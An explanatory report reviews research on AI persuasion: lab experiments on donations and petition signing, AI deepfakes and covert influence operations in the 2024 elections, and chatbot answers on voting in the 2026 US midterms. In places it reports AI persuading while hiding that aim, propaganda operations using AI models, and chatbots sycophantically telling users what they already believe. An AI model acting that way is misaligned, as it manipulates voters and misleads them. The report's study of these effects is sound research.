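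Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the apparent lack of large effects outside experiments, and guesses that AI's overall ability is between that of an average person and an average professional. This guess is based on a much broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships and capturing mass attention, so it is compatible with AI winning a 14-minute written argument.

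### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Afterwards, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 17 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6 pence.

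The article describes this as nearly three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from almost nothing to 13 pence. The difference between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, at 10.8 pence (confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about ordinary donations. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any difference in donations.

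### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published in April 2026 by five of the same researchers, tested actions closer to politics in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as proportional representation, facial recognition and the right of asylum seekers to work. A model spent about seven minutes trying to get the person to sign and was instructed to hide that aim, while the control group talked with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

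Everyone then had the chance to sign the petition. The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, accepted updates from the organization behind the petition and clicked a button. They also measured donations and, in the first experiment, how many times people would click on the screen when each click raised three pence for the organization.

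| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directing money to the organization rather than elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | Not measured |
| Clicks to raise money, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |

In the second experiment, the conversations produced about one extra signature for every five people. The increase since September does not show that models improved, because the prompts and some of the petitions also changed. The result for clicking depended largely on one petition about child poverty.

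The researchers found these effects similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in other petition experiments, though those experiments varied widely. The control group rated the petition and had the same chance to sign it but was given no arguments for it, so the measured effect includes whatever a persuasive leaflet would have achieved. Participants may also have signed partly to please the researchers who were paying them.

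### Opinions and actions

The experiments included many versions of the chatbot, and the versions that changed opinions most did not also produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in September, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in March. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

These correlations compare versions of the chatbot rather than individuals, so they don't rule out that people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. They are also imprecise. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 is consistent with anything from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. The effects on signing differed so little between strategies that even a real relationship would have been hard to detect.

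The results for information are stronger evidence of a gap between opinion and action. Of the eight strategies in March, telling the model to supply facts about the issue had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on signing, which it raised by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from small verbal commitments to a pledge raised it by 20.6. A prompt that described all the strategies and let the model choose raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. In both experiments, the chatbot versions that participants felt, on average, they had learned more from had larger effects on opinions, but not on signing.

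A likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. Supporters are already convinced that a cause is good but may need prompting to act. Political scientists similarly distinguish persuading opponents from mobilizing supporters.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a different mismatch, between what people believed and what they wrote. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could move belief substantially in both directions. But the models' arguments against the theory had a large effect on participants' mock social media posts, while their arguments for it had little.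 People may hesitate to repeat in public a claim they have only just begun to find plausible.

### What opinion tests can miss

A safety test that measures only opinions could therefore underestimate a model's effect on what people do. In the March experiment, every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points, including some that had no statistically significant effect on opinions.

Comparing models only by their effect on opinions can also mislead. Suppose a developer trained a model to make fewer factual claims when it argues about politics. The model would probably change opinions less, and the developer might conclude that it was safer, but it could still be just as good at getting supporters to act. A test that recruits only people who disagree with the model would miss this ability almost entirely. A test would be more informative if it included people who already agree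 and measured whether participants take a real action.

A developer would want to measure a chatbot's effect on both opinions and actions, because winning over opponents and mobilizing supporters are different uses. The donation experiment also shows how much the results depend on the instructions. The researchers replaced the usual information prompt with one about what each donation achieves, because the April study had found that kind of information effective at getting people to act. The models' lead over debaters in changing opinions would not by itself have predicted their success with donations.

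### The distance to a vote

Signing a petition takes less than a minute, and participants signed on the same screen immediately after the conversation. A vote may come weeks later, after the voter has heard from the other side, and may require a trip to a polling station. Voters also choose between candidates and are often loyal to a party, while few people have a similar attachment to a petition on trees or pig farming. Hackenburg and colleagues say AI's effect may differ for higher-stakes decisions, including the choice of candidate.

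The conversations worked mainly on people who already agreed, so signing a petition is closer to turning out to vote than to switching candidates. But a supporter who stays home on election day may have stronger reasons than one who doesn't sign a petition. Neither study measured turnout. Researchers could test the effect on turnout in the United States, where public records show who voted, though not for whom.

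## The elections of 2024

More than 70 countries held elections in 2024, the first big election year since chatbots and convincing voice clones became available to almost anyone. *The apocalypse that wasn't* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) puts the number of eligible voters at 3.7 billion. Many experts had expected AI to sway some of these elections. Researchers and companies that looked for its influence found fake recordings and covert propaganda, but no national result they could attribute to AI. However, they were mostly looking for fakes, and hardly any campaign used the kind of persuasive conversation the experiments had tested.

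### What people feared

An incident in Slovakia in September 2023 shaped expectations. Two days before the parliamentary election, a fake audio recording went viral in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Slovak law restricts campaign coverage in the last 48 hours before an election, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party then lost to Smer, led by Robert Fico, who was friendlier to Russia, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake.

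Smer won by about five percentage points. For the recording to have kept Šimečka from first place, at least one voter in 40 would have had to switch from his party directly to Fico's, or about one in 20 if those voters left for other parties instead. Either effect would be far larger than the one voter in 800 that Kalla and Broockman estimate for ordinary campaign contact, although a last-minute accusation of fraud isn't ordinary campaigning. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, judge the recording's effect unclear. They cite the researchers Nadal and Jančárik, who argue that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia explain both why the recording spread and why Fico won.

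Warnings about AI and elections were widespread by early 2024. The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. Simon and Altay quote one forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon." They also cite surveys in which 84 percent of people in eight countries worried about AI being used to make fake content, and 79 percent of AI researchers were seriously concerned about the manipulation of public opinion.

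Simon and Altay sort the fears about AI and elections into six groups. The first three are that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each voter. The others are that chatbots would give voters wrong answers, that nobody would know what was real anymore, and that people would come to trust AI companions as they trust friends. Most of the monitoring in 2024 dealt with the first two groups.

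### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of homes received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message encouraged voters to skip the election, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind it. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician made the audio for him and said it took 20 minutes and cost $1.

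Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer cited this as evidence that his calls had not suppressed turnout, but it shows only that they did not change the winner, since some of Biden's supporters could still have stayed home. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, doubt that the calls had much effect, because recipients had to believe that the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. They also point out that Kramer could have hired a human impersonator to record the same message.

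The law treated the calls much as it would have treated calls from a human impersonator. In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids callers to display false caller information to defraud or harm people. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024).

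In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 criminal charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that the defense argued, among other things, that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

In a separate lawsuit by the League of Women Voters, Kramer did not appear in court and lost by default. In November 2025, a federal judge ordered him to pay three voters a total of $22,500. The order also bars him from running similar schemes, and the companies the League sued have settled, according to Free Speech For People, a legal group that represented the plaintiffs. Kramer told reporters he would not pay the voters or the fine, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

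### The Munich accord

At the Munich Security Conference on February 16, 2024, less than a month after the calls, twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. They promised to develop ways of labeling and detecting deceptive election content, to look for it on their services and to tell the public what they were doing about it. The accord was voluntary and had no penalties. It covered realistic AI-made audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or officials, or that mislead people about how to vote, but not a chatbot's written arguments for a candidate.

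Meta and OpenAI both acted against fake images. Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reports that in the month before the US election, the company's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates. OpenAI (2024) estimates that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the same five people. In May 2024, OpenAI also joined the steering committee of an industry group that sets a standard for recording where an image came from.

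It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the accord. OpenAI had announced in January, a month before Munich, that its image generator would decline requests to depict real people and would attach credentials to its images. The number of refusals is also a poor measure of how much deception was prevented, because a request for a harmless cartoon of Trump counts the same as one for a fake arrest photo, and anyone refused could try a different tool.

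The accord did little to restrain the people who could spread a fake most widely. X had signed it, but the company's owner, Elon Musk, reposted an AI-made video in which Harris appeared to make discriminatory remarks, and he left out the label that marked the original as a parody. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that the video's spread peaked after his post.

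### Counting the fakes

In May 2024, the same institute reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. Its researchers later confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during that summer's British campaign and 11 more in the European Parliament and French elections combined, as reported in *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) by the engineering institution IET.

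The US campaign had far more, though the researchers still called the volume moderate. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a law firm's summary of the institute's US study, lists faked statements by candidates, invented celebrity endorsements and networks of automated accounts with apparent links to Russia and China. The researchers also traced how three well-known fakes spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared the Harris video all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, not to bots. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Trump, and news organizations helped spread it by reporting that it was fake.

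In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* (Stockwell, 2025), the institute's lead researcher told a parliamentary committee that there was no conclusive evidence that AI-made disinformation had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Such disinformation was rare compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and it mostly reached people who already agreed with it.

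These counts depend heavily on what researchers include. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) reviewed 482 news articles and identified 14 AI cases in France alone between January and mid-July 2024, more than the Turing researchers found in France and the European Parliament elections together. But DGAP's cases also included parody and voter profiling. The Turing researchers, who worked largely from published reports, counted only confirmed cases that went viral. They could therefore have missed fakes that circulated in private groups, fakes that nobody recognized, and almost all AI-written text, which leaves few signs of its origin.

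In one survey, 48 percent of Americans said that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. This seems to contradict the findings above, but people cannot know how they would have voted without deepfakes, and many may have been thinking of one that confirmed a choice they had already made.

Clegg reports a broader count from Meta, in which AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during the year's major elections. Simon and Altay collect several similar figures.

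| Who counted | What they examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Misinformation rated by fact-checkers on its platforms | Less than 1% |
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| Logically Facts | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Fact-checked content in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| News Literacy Project | Misinformation about the US election | About 6% |

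The figures are low everywhere, and the Indian one is especially useful because it comes from a messaging app that fact-checkers cannot easily monitor. The other figures cover only what fact-checkers or researchers chose to examine. Meta's percentage also compares AI content on political and social topics with misinformation on every topic, so AI's share of political misinformation alone could be higher. All of the figures are shares of items, not views, so a fake that reaches 50 million people counts as much as one that reaches 50.

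Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In 22 cases candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning, in 19 of them apparently to improve their materials. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the other 35 were attempts at political deception.

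They then estimated that each deceptive item could have been made without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, for no more than a few hundred dollars. Campaigns and their supporters also produced many "cheap fakes," such as slowed-down footage of Harris that made her seem to slur her words. In the News Literacy Project's collection, these were seven times as common as AI content.

The database recorded only cases that journalists had noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many may be missing, though a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began in September 2023, had only 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates are persuasive for a recording or a picture, which someone makes once and distributes to everyone. They do not apply to conversations, because a campaign that wanted to hold 200,000 tailored conversations without AI would have to pay people to hold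 each one.

### Covert operations and ordinary use

AI companies can see activity that outside observers can't, because their customers' requests pass through their systems. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that by October the company had disrupted more than 20 deceptive or hostile operations that used its models. Four of these had produced election content, and only one, in Rwanda, dealt exclusively with an election. An Iranian group had generated comments and long articles about the US election, an Israeli firm had briefly produced comments about India's, and a network concerned mainly with Azerbaijan had commented on the European Parliament elections in France.

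Most of the posts OpenAI found got few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI placed all four networks in the second of six categories on a scale of how far an operation spreads, which means they reached few real people. The deception that got the most attention in that report was a hoax about the use of AI that was not itself AI-generated.

Clegg describes a similar pattern at Meta, which removed about 20 new covert operations in 2024. Generative AI had made their operators only slightly more productive, and most of the operations had struggled to find a real audience. Some of the activity had moved to services with fewer safeguards. Videos that US intelligence agencies linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps. China also used AI in Taiwan's January election, to make deepfake videos about a supposed "secret history" of the outgoing president. *AI-pocalypse Now?*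 (Carr and Köhler, 2024) reports that Microsoft called this the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election.

Both companies could report only on operations they had caught. OpenAI can't see what someone does with an open model on a private computer, and both companies have an interest in finding that their products did little harm. Engagement is also only a rough measure of influence, since people can read a post and change their minds without clicking anything. Still, a network whose posts hardly anyone shares is unlikely to have changed many votes.

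A study by Wack and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, shows what such operations can gain from AI even without a large audience. It examined DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models in 2023. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

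AI mainly helped DCWeekly produce more articles at the same quality. Other changes the site may have made in the same period could explain some of the growth. The survey also could not show how many people found the articles on their own. The result still fits the companies' accounts, because an operation that writes twice as much still has to get people to read it.

Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) focuses more on ordinary users. Election-related activity made up less than 0.5 percent of Claude use over the year and just over 1 percent in the weeks before the US election. To find out what people wanted, Anthropic used Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic without exposing individual ones. In about two-thirds of the election conversations, users asked Claude to explain or analyze politics. Anthropic took action about 100 times against users who broke its election rules,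 through warnings and some bans. Most of the violations found with Clio involved campaigning.

The Clio analysis covered the free and paid versions of Anthropic's own chat service. Anyone building a chatbot for voters would more likely have connected their own software to Claude, and the analysis did not include those conversations. The figures also don't show whether Claude's explanations changed anyone's opinion, because Anthropic counted topics and violations, and even an innocent question about tax policy can get an answer that influences a voter.

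### Romania's annulled vote

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been far behind in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Romanian intelligence documents released that week described a coordinated TikTok campaign that used networks of accounts and paid influencers, and suggested that a foreign state was involved. Russia was the obvious suspect, but it denied involvement.

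The court's ruling mentions the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, along with undeclared campaign money, but it does not identify any AI-made recording, image or text, or explain what AI contributed. Some accounts nonetheless present this as an election that AI disrupted. TikTok's recommendation system is AI in the broad sense, but it is not a language model and does not write arguments.

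The Romanian case is therefore poor evidence that generative AI can sway voters. Nobody has measured whether the TikTok campaign won Georgescu votes. If it did, it did so by showing him to millions of people who had barely heard of him, which fits Tappin's argument about exposure. Romania held the election again in May 2025, after the authorities had barred Georgescu from running.

### Whether the fears were overblown

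Simon and Altay think that the evidence from 2024 confirms what political scientists should have expected. A false story needs an audience, and there was already more misinformation online than people wanted to read. People who look for it want stories that suit their views, and they don't much care how well those stories are made. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, which AI cannot easily imitate. They say a shaky phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a polished fake from a stranger.

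They also point to large experiments in which the volume of political advertising made little difference. In one, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effects. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in turnout or in opinions of the candidates. Since hundreds of professional advertisements did so little, large amounts of cheap AI content probably won't do much more.

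This argument is stronger for posts, pictures and advertisements than for conversations. Simon and Altay wrote that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, which was a fair reading of Chen and colleagues' first experiments. Newer chatbots have since proved more persuasive than campaign advertisements and expert debaters. Simon and Altay's point about the cost of getting people into a conversation has held up better.

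*Generative Propaganda* (2025) accepts that there were fewer deceptive deepfakes than people had expected but disputes the usual explanations, that deepfakes were too crude or too hard to distribute. It finds that influencers and political consultants mostly used AI openly, or to flatter their own side, because they wanted to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If deepfakes were simply useless, they should stay rare in later elections, but if people avoided them for fear of the consequences, they could quickly become more common once the consequences seem mild. Kramer's acquittal and unpaid fine are unlikely to have deterred anyone.

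Others think that AI did real harm that did not show up in the election results. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and entrenching misleading impressions of candidates. Stockwell describes people who could no longer tell whether election material was genuine. In Britain, a real candidate for the Reform party received online abuse after rumors spread that the candidate was an AI invention. In the United States, some people claimed that Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was fake. Pornographic deepfakes also targeted women in British politics, which could discourage others from running.

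Simon and Altay would not deny most of this. They argue that the fixation on swayed votes draws attention away from such harassment and from older threats, such as the intimidation of election officials. The security company Recorded Future disagrees with them more directly. Its report *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024) lists 82 deepfakes of public figures and asserts that deepfakes had "tangible impacts on elections." But the list doesn't show whether the deepfakes changed any votes, and the company sells protection against such threats.

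Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) found that disinformation had become more sophisticated in the elections of 2025. It also found attempts to reduce turnout and to plant false information where chatbots would pick it up.

### Why 2024 was a weak test of chatbots

Few campaigns tried to persuade voters with chatbots in 2024. Simon and Altay cite a post-election review by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, which found that most campaign teams used AI to draft emails and social media posts or to organize events. Staff often didn't know how to do more with it. The largest providers' rules also limited what campaigns could do. OpenAI did not allow anyone to build applications for political campaigning, saying it was still learning how effective its tools were at personalized persuasion, and Anthropic prohibited campaigning too. One British candidate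 ran with a chatbot called AI Steve, but it was used to collect the public's questions and help turn them into policies.

Voters got little of their news from chatbots either. In a 2024 survey of six countries, 24 percent of people said they had used generative AI to get information, but only 5 percent had used it for the latest news. Lin and colleagues' chatbots could already shift opinions of Harris and Trump that year, but hardly anyone outside a study was having such conversations with a chatbot.

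Most of the monitoring would have missed persuasive chatbots if campaigns had used them. The Turing researchers counted fakes, Meta's partners rated false claims, and WIRED's database depended on journalists noticing something unusual. A chatbot that cited accurate facts in favor of one candidate would have given none of them anything to report, though the British experiments with 19 models suggest that it could be very persuasive.

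Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in the polls or in some other anomaly. This is right for a large effect, and they accept that subtler ones remain possible. Polling averages often miss the margin of a presidential election by two points or more, so a one-point shift would be hard to distinguish from ordinary polling error. Even a one-point shift would take enormous effort, since the chatbot in the earlier example had to reach half of all voters to produce one.

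To detect such a shift directly, researchers would have to compare voters who had talked with a chatbot to similar voters who had not. Each group would need about 20,000 people to distinguish a difference of one percentage point in their votes from chance. Nobody ran such a study in 2024. In *Lessons Learned*, Stockwell (2025) called for researchers to get better access to social media data before the next elections. Chatbot conversations are harder to study than public posts because usually only the user and the company can see them.

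## The US midterm elections of 2026

In 2024, hardly anyone outside an experiment discussed candidates with a chatbot. Before the congressional elections of November 3, 2026, millions of Americans did so on their own, and a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters. In tests, chatbots usually rejected well-known falsehoods about elections, but they often gave incomplete or outdated answers about how to vote. No one knows how many votes any of this changed.

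### How many people asked a chatbot

By February 2026, 49 percent of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). But in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, only 8 percent were using chatbots for information about the elections, which would be about 21 million people (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026).

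A news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), lists the purposes these people named. They could name more than one.

| What they wanted | Share of those using chatbots for the election | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' positions on issues | 76% | 6.1% |
| A check on something they had heard or read | 71% | 5.7% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% | 5.2% |
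| Suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for | 40% | 3.2% |
| Registration, polling places or voting by mail | 40% | 3.2% |

The figures in the first column come from only 427 people and have a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points. Eleven percent of adults under 50 used chatbots this way, compared with 4 percent of older adults.

Earlier polls had similar results. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15 percent of 1,892 registered voters polled in May said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. People often don't follow through on their plans, which may be why Pew's October figure is lower. The newsletter Anchor Change reports a poll in which 9 percent of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter.

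Many more people probably saw AI-written election information without looking for it, because Google often places an AI summary above its search results. In Caucus AI's poll, 62 percent of voters planned to learn about candidates through Google. But the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that in February Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links. The share of voters who read an AI summary about a candidate could therefore be well below 62 percent.

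Pew's figures cover what people were looking for, but not how much they relied on the answers. In interviews for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they used chatbots for lesser-known races that get little news coverage. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. Voters could be easier to persuade about obscure races because they know least about them. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, less informed people were easier to persuade.

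### Mistakes about how to vote

Several organizations tested chatbots on election questions, and the share of answers with factual errors ranged from zero to more than a third. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, ran two rounds of tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports results from Forum AI, which evaluates AI models. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports the most detailed test, carried out for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism.

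| Test | Date | Chatbots | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 497 answers | Factual errors in 8.2% (ChatGPT) and 6.9% (Google) |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 402 answers | No factual errors |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Over 3,100 questions on all news topics | Factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers |
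| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark | 900 answers to ordinary questions in English | 12% outdated or inaccurate, another 16% incomplete |

The tests differed in what they asked and what they counted as an error. States United asked about facts such as registration deadlines and primary dates. In its second round, many of Google's answers were lists of links, which contain no statements that could be wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they asked questions whose answers depend on a voter's circumstances. The error rate they found is therefore probably higher than a typical voter would encounter.

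Forum AI's most quoted figure is that 90 percent of election answers failed. An answer could fail for inaccuracy, bias or its choice of sources, so one with every fact right could still fail. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, interprets the figure to mean that chatbots asked to check facts are wrong "nearly every time." The 36 percent figure for factual errors does not support that interpretation.

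Chatbots have probably become more accurate on election questions since 2024. Early that year, experts judged about half of 130 election answers from five models inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. That sample was small, and its results can't be compared exactly with those from 2026 because the methods differ. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots were becoming more accurate, and that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead.

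De la Fuente and colleagues also asked every question in Spanish. The table gives the share of answers that were accurate and complete.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | About 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

Most of the decline in Spanish came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot. The share of outdated and inaccurate answers also rose, from 12 to 18 percent.

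Recent changes in the law caused many of the errors. A court had ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot just because the voter wrote the wrong date on the envelope, but every model gave the old rule in at least one language. In Arizona, five of the six models gave the deadline for fixing a mismatched signature as five business days after the election. The 2026 law allowed five calendar days, so a voter who relied on that answer could have missed the deadline. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as November 4 instead of November 3.

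The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can check the signature instead if the number is missing. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. A voter who doesn't know about a rule can't ask about it directly, so the broader questions are probably closer to what voters actually ask.

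The researchers asked each question only once, although a model's answers to the same question can vary. They tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that companies add to their consumer apps. AI companies also had several months to correct mistakes before November, including through the election-information partnerships that OpenAI and Anthropic had set up.

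### False claims about elections

Chatbots did better when a question contained a false or misleading claim. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each model five leading questions per state, on subjects such as voting by noncitizens and tampering with voting machines. The models refuted the claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 English answers and 7 Spanish ones, out of 300 in each language, and most of the rest were ambiguous.

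The high rate may depend on how much journalists had already written about a claim. The models were best at answering specific allegations of past fraud, which fact-checkers had covered extensively. Five of the six models failed to refute a vaguer claim about "ballot harvesting," the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. A chatbot would find no fact-checks of a rumor that started in one county a week before the election.

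NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found a somewhat lower rate in August, when chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies how people check information online, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic." Morgan Wack, who worked on the DCWeekly study, also thinks search engines are the right comparison, because they never gave neutral information either.

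### Advice about candidates

Chatbots can help a voter choose without formally endorsing anyone. In sample answers collected by Evertune, which sells tools for monitoring what AI models tell people, ChatGPT and Gemini declined to say whom to vote for and instead offered a comparison or advice about priorities. But McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were recommending candidates. Both can be true, because a user who first lists their priorities may get a comparison that clearly favors one candidate.

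Johnson's conversation shows how this can happen. ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could judge candidates by criteria he chose. He said he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Trump's Make America Great Again movement and leans left on immigration. On the Senate race, ChatGPT described several immigration positions held by the Republican incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito. It said it had found less about her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and had avoided assuming she held her party's usual views.

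The answer was careful, but it still gave Johnson more information about one candidate than the other. In the British experiments with 19 models, chatbots that made more factual claims generally persuaded more people, so candidates with a long public record could have an advantage even if a chatbot treats everyone fairly. Velez similarly told the Inquirer that current tools probably favor more vocal candidates. But the extra information could also hurt a candidate, because a voter may dislike what they learn.

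Chatbots can also leave candidates out. In States United's second round, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list in 88.9 percent of answers about who was running for governor, and Google's written summaries did so in 44.4 percent. Every written answer about Arizona's race, which had at least nine candidates, was incomplete. None of these answers counted as a factual error, because the people named were running. Candidates were still entering the races during the tests, so the lists may have been more complete by November.

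Researchers also worry that chatbots agree too readily with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser." Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that supports the way someone already leans, leaving them more confident but no better informed.

It is unclear how common this was in election advice. The high refutation rates are some evidence against it, since the models contradicted false claims even when the question was worded as if they were true. But those were single questions from users with no history, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that models could agree more with users in a longer conversation. States United tried to test personalization with a Google account that had a history of election-skeptic browsing. All 79 answers the account received were lists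 of links, because Google had just changed its format, so the test could not show whether the browsing history would have affected a written answer.

In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that a team at MIT is studying how AI answers about elections differ between users. The team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but Adam Berinsky, one of its leaders, said voters should not treat AI as a neutral source.

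If chatbots mostly reinforce existing views, they will win over few voters from the other side. They could still affect turnout, since chatbots in the British petition experiments got people to act mainly when those people already agreed. The effects on the two parties' supporters would partly cancel out.

### How a chatbot's answer differs from a campaign message

A campaign's main expense is getting voters into a conversation, but a voter who asks ChatGPT about a Senate race has already started one. A slanted answer, whether deliberate or accidental, reaches that voter at no extra cost.

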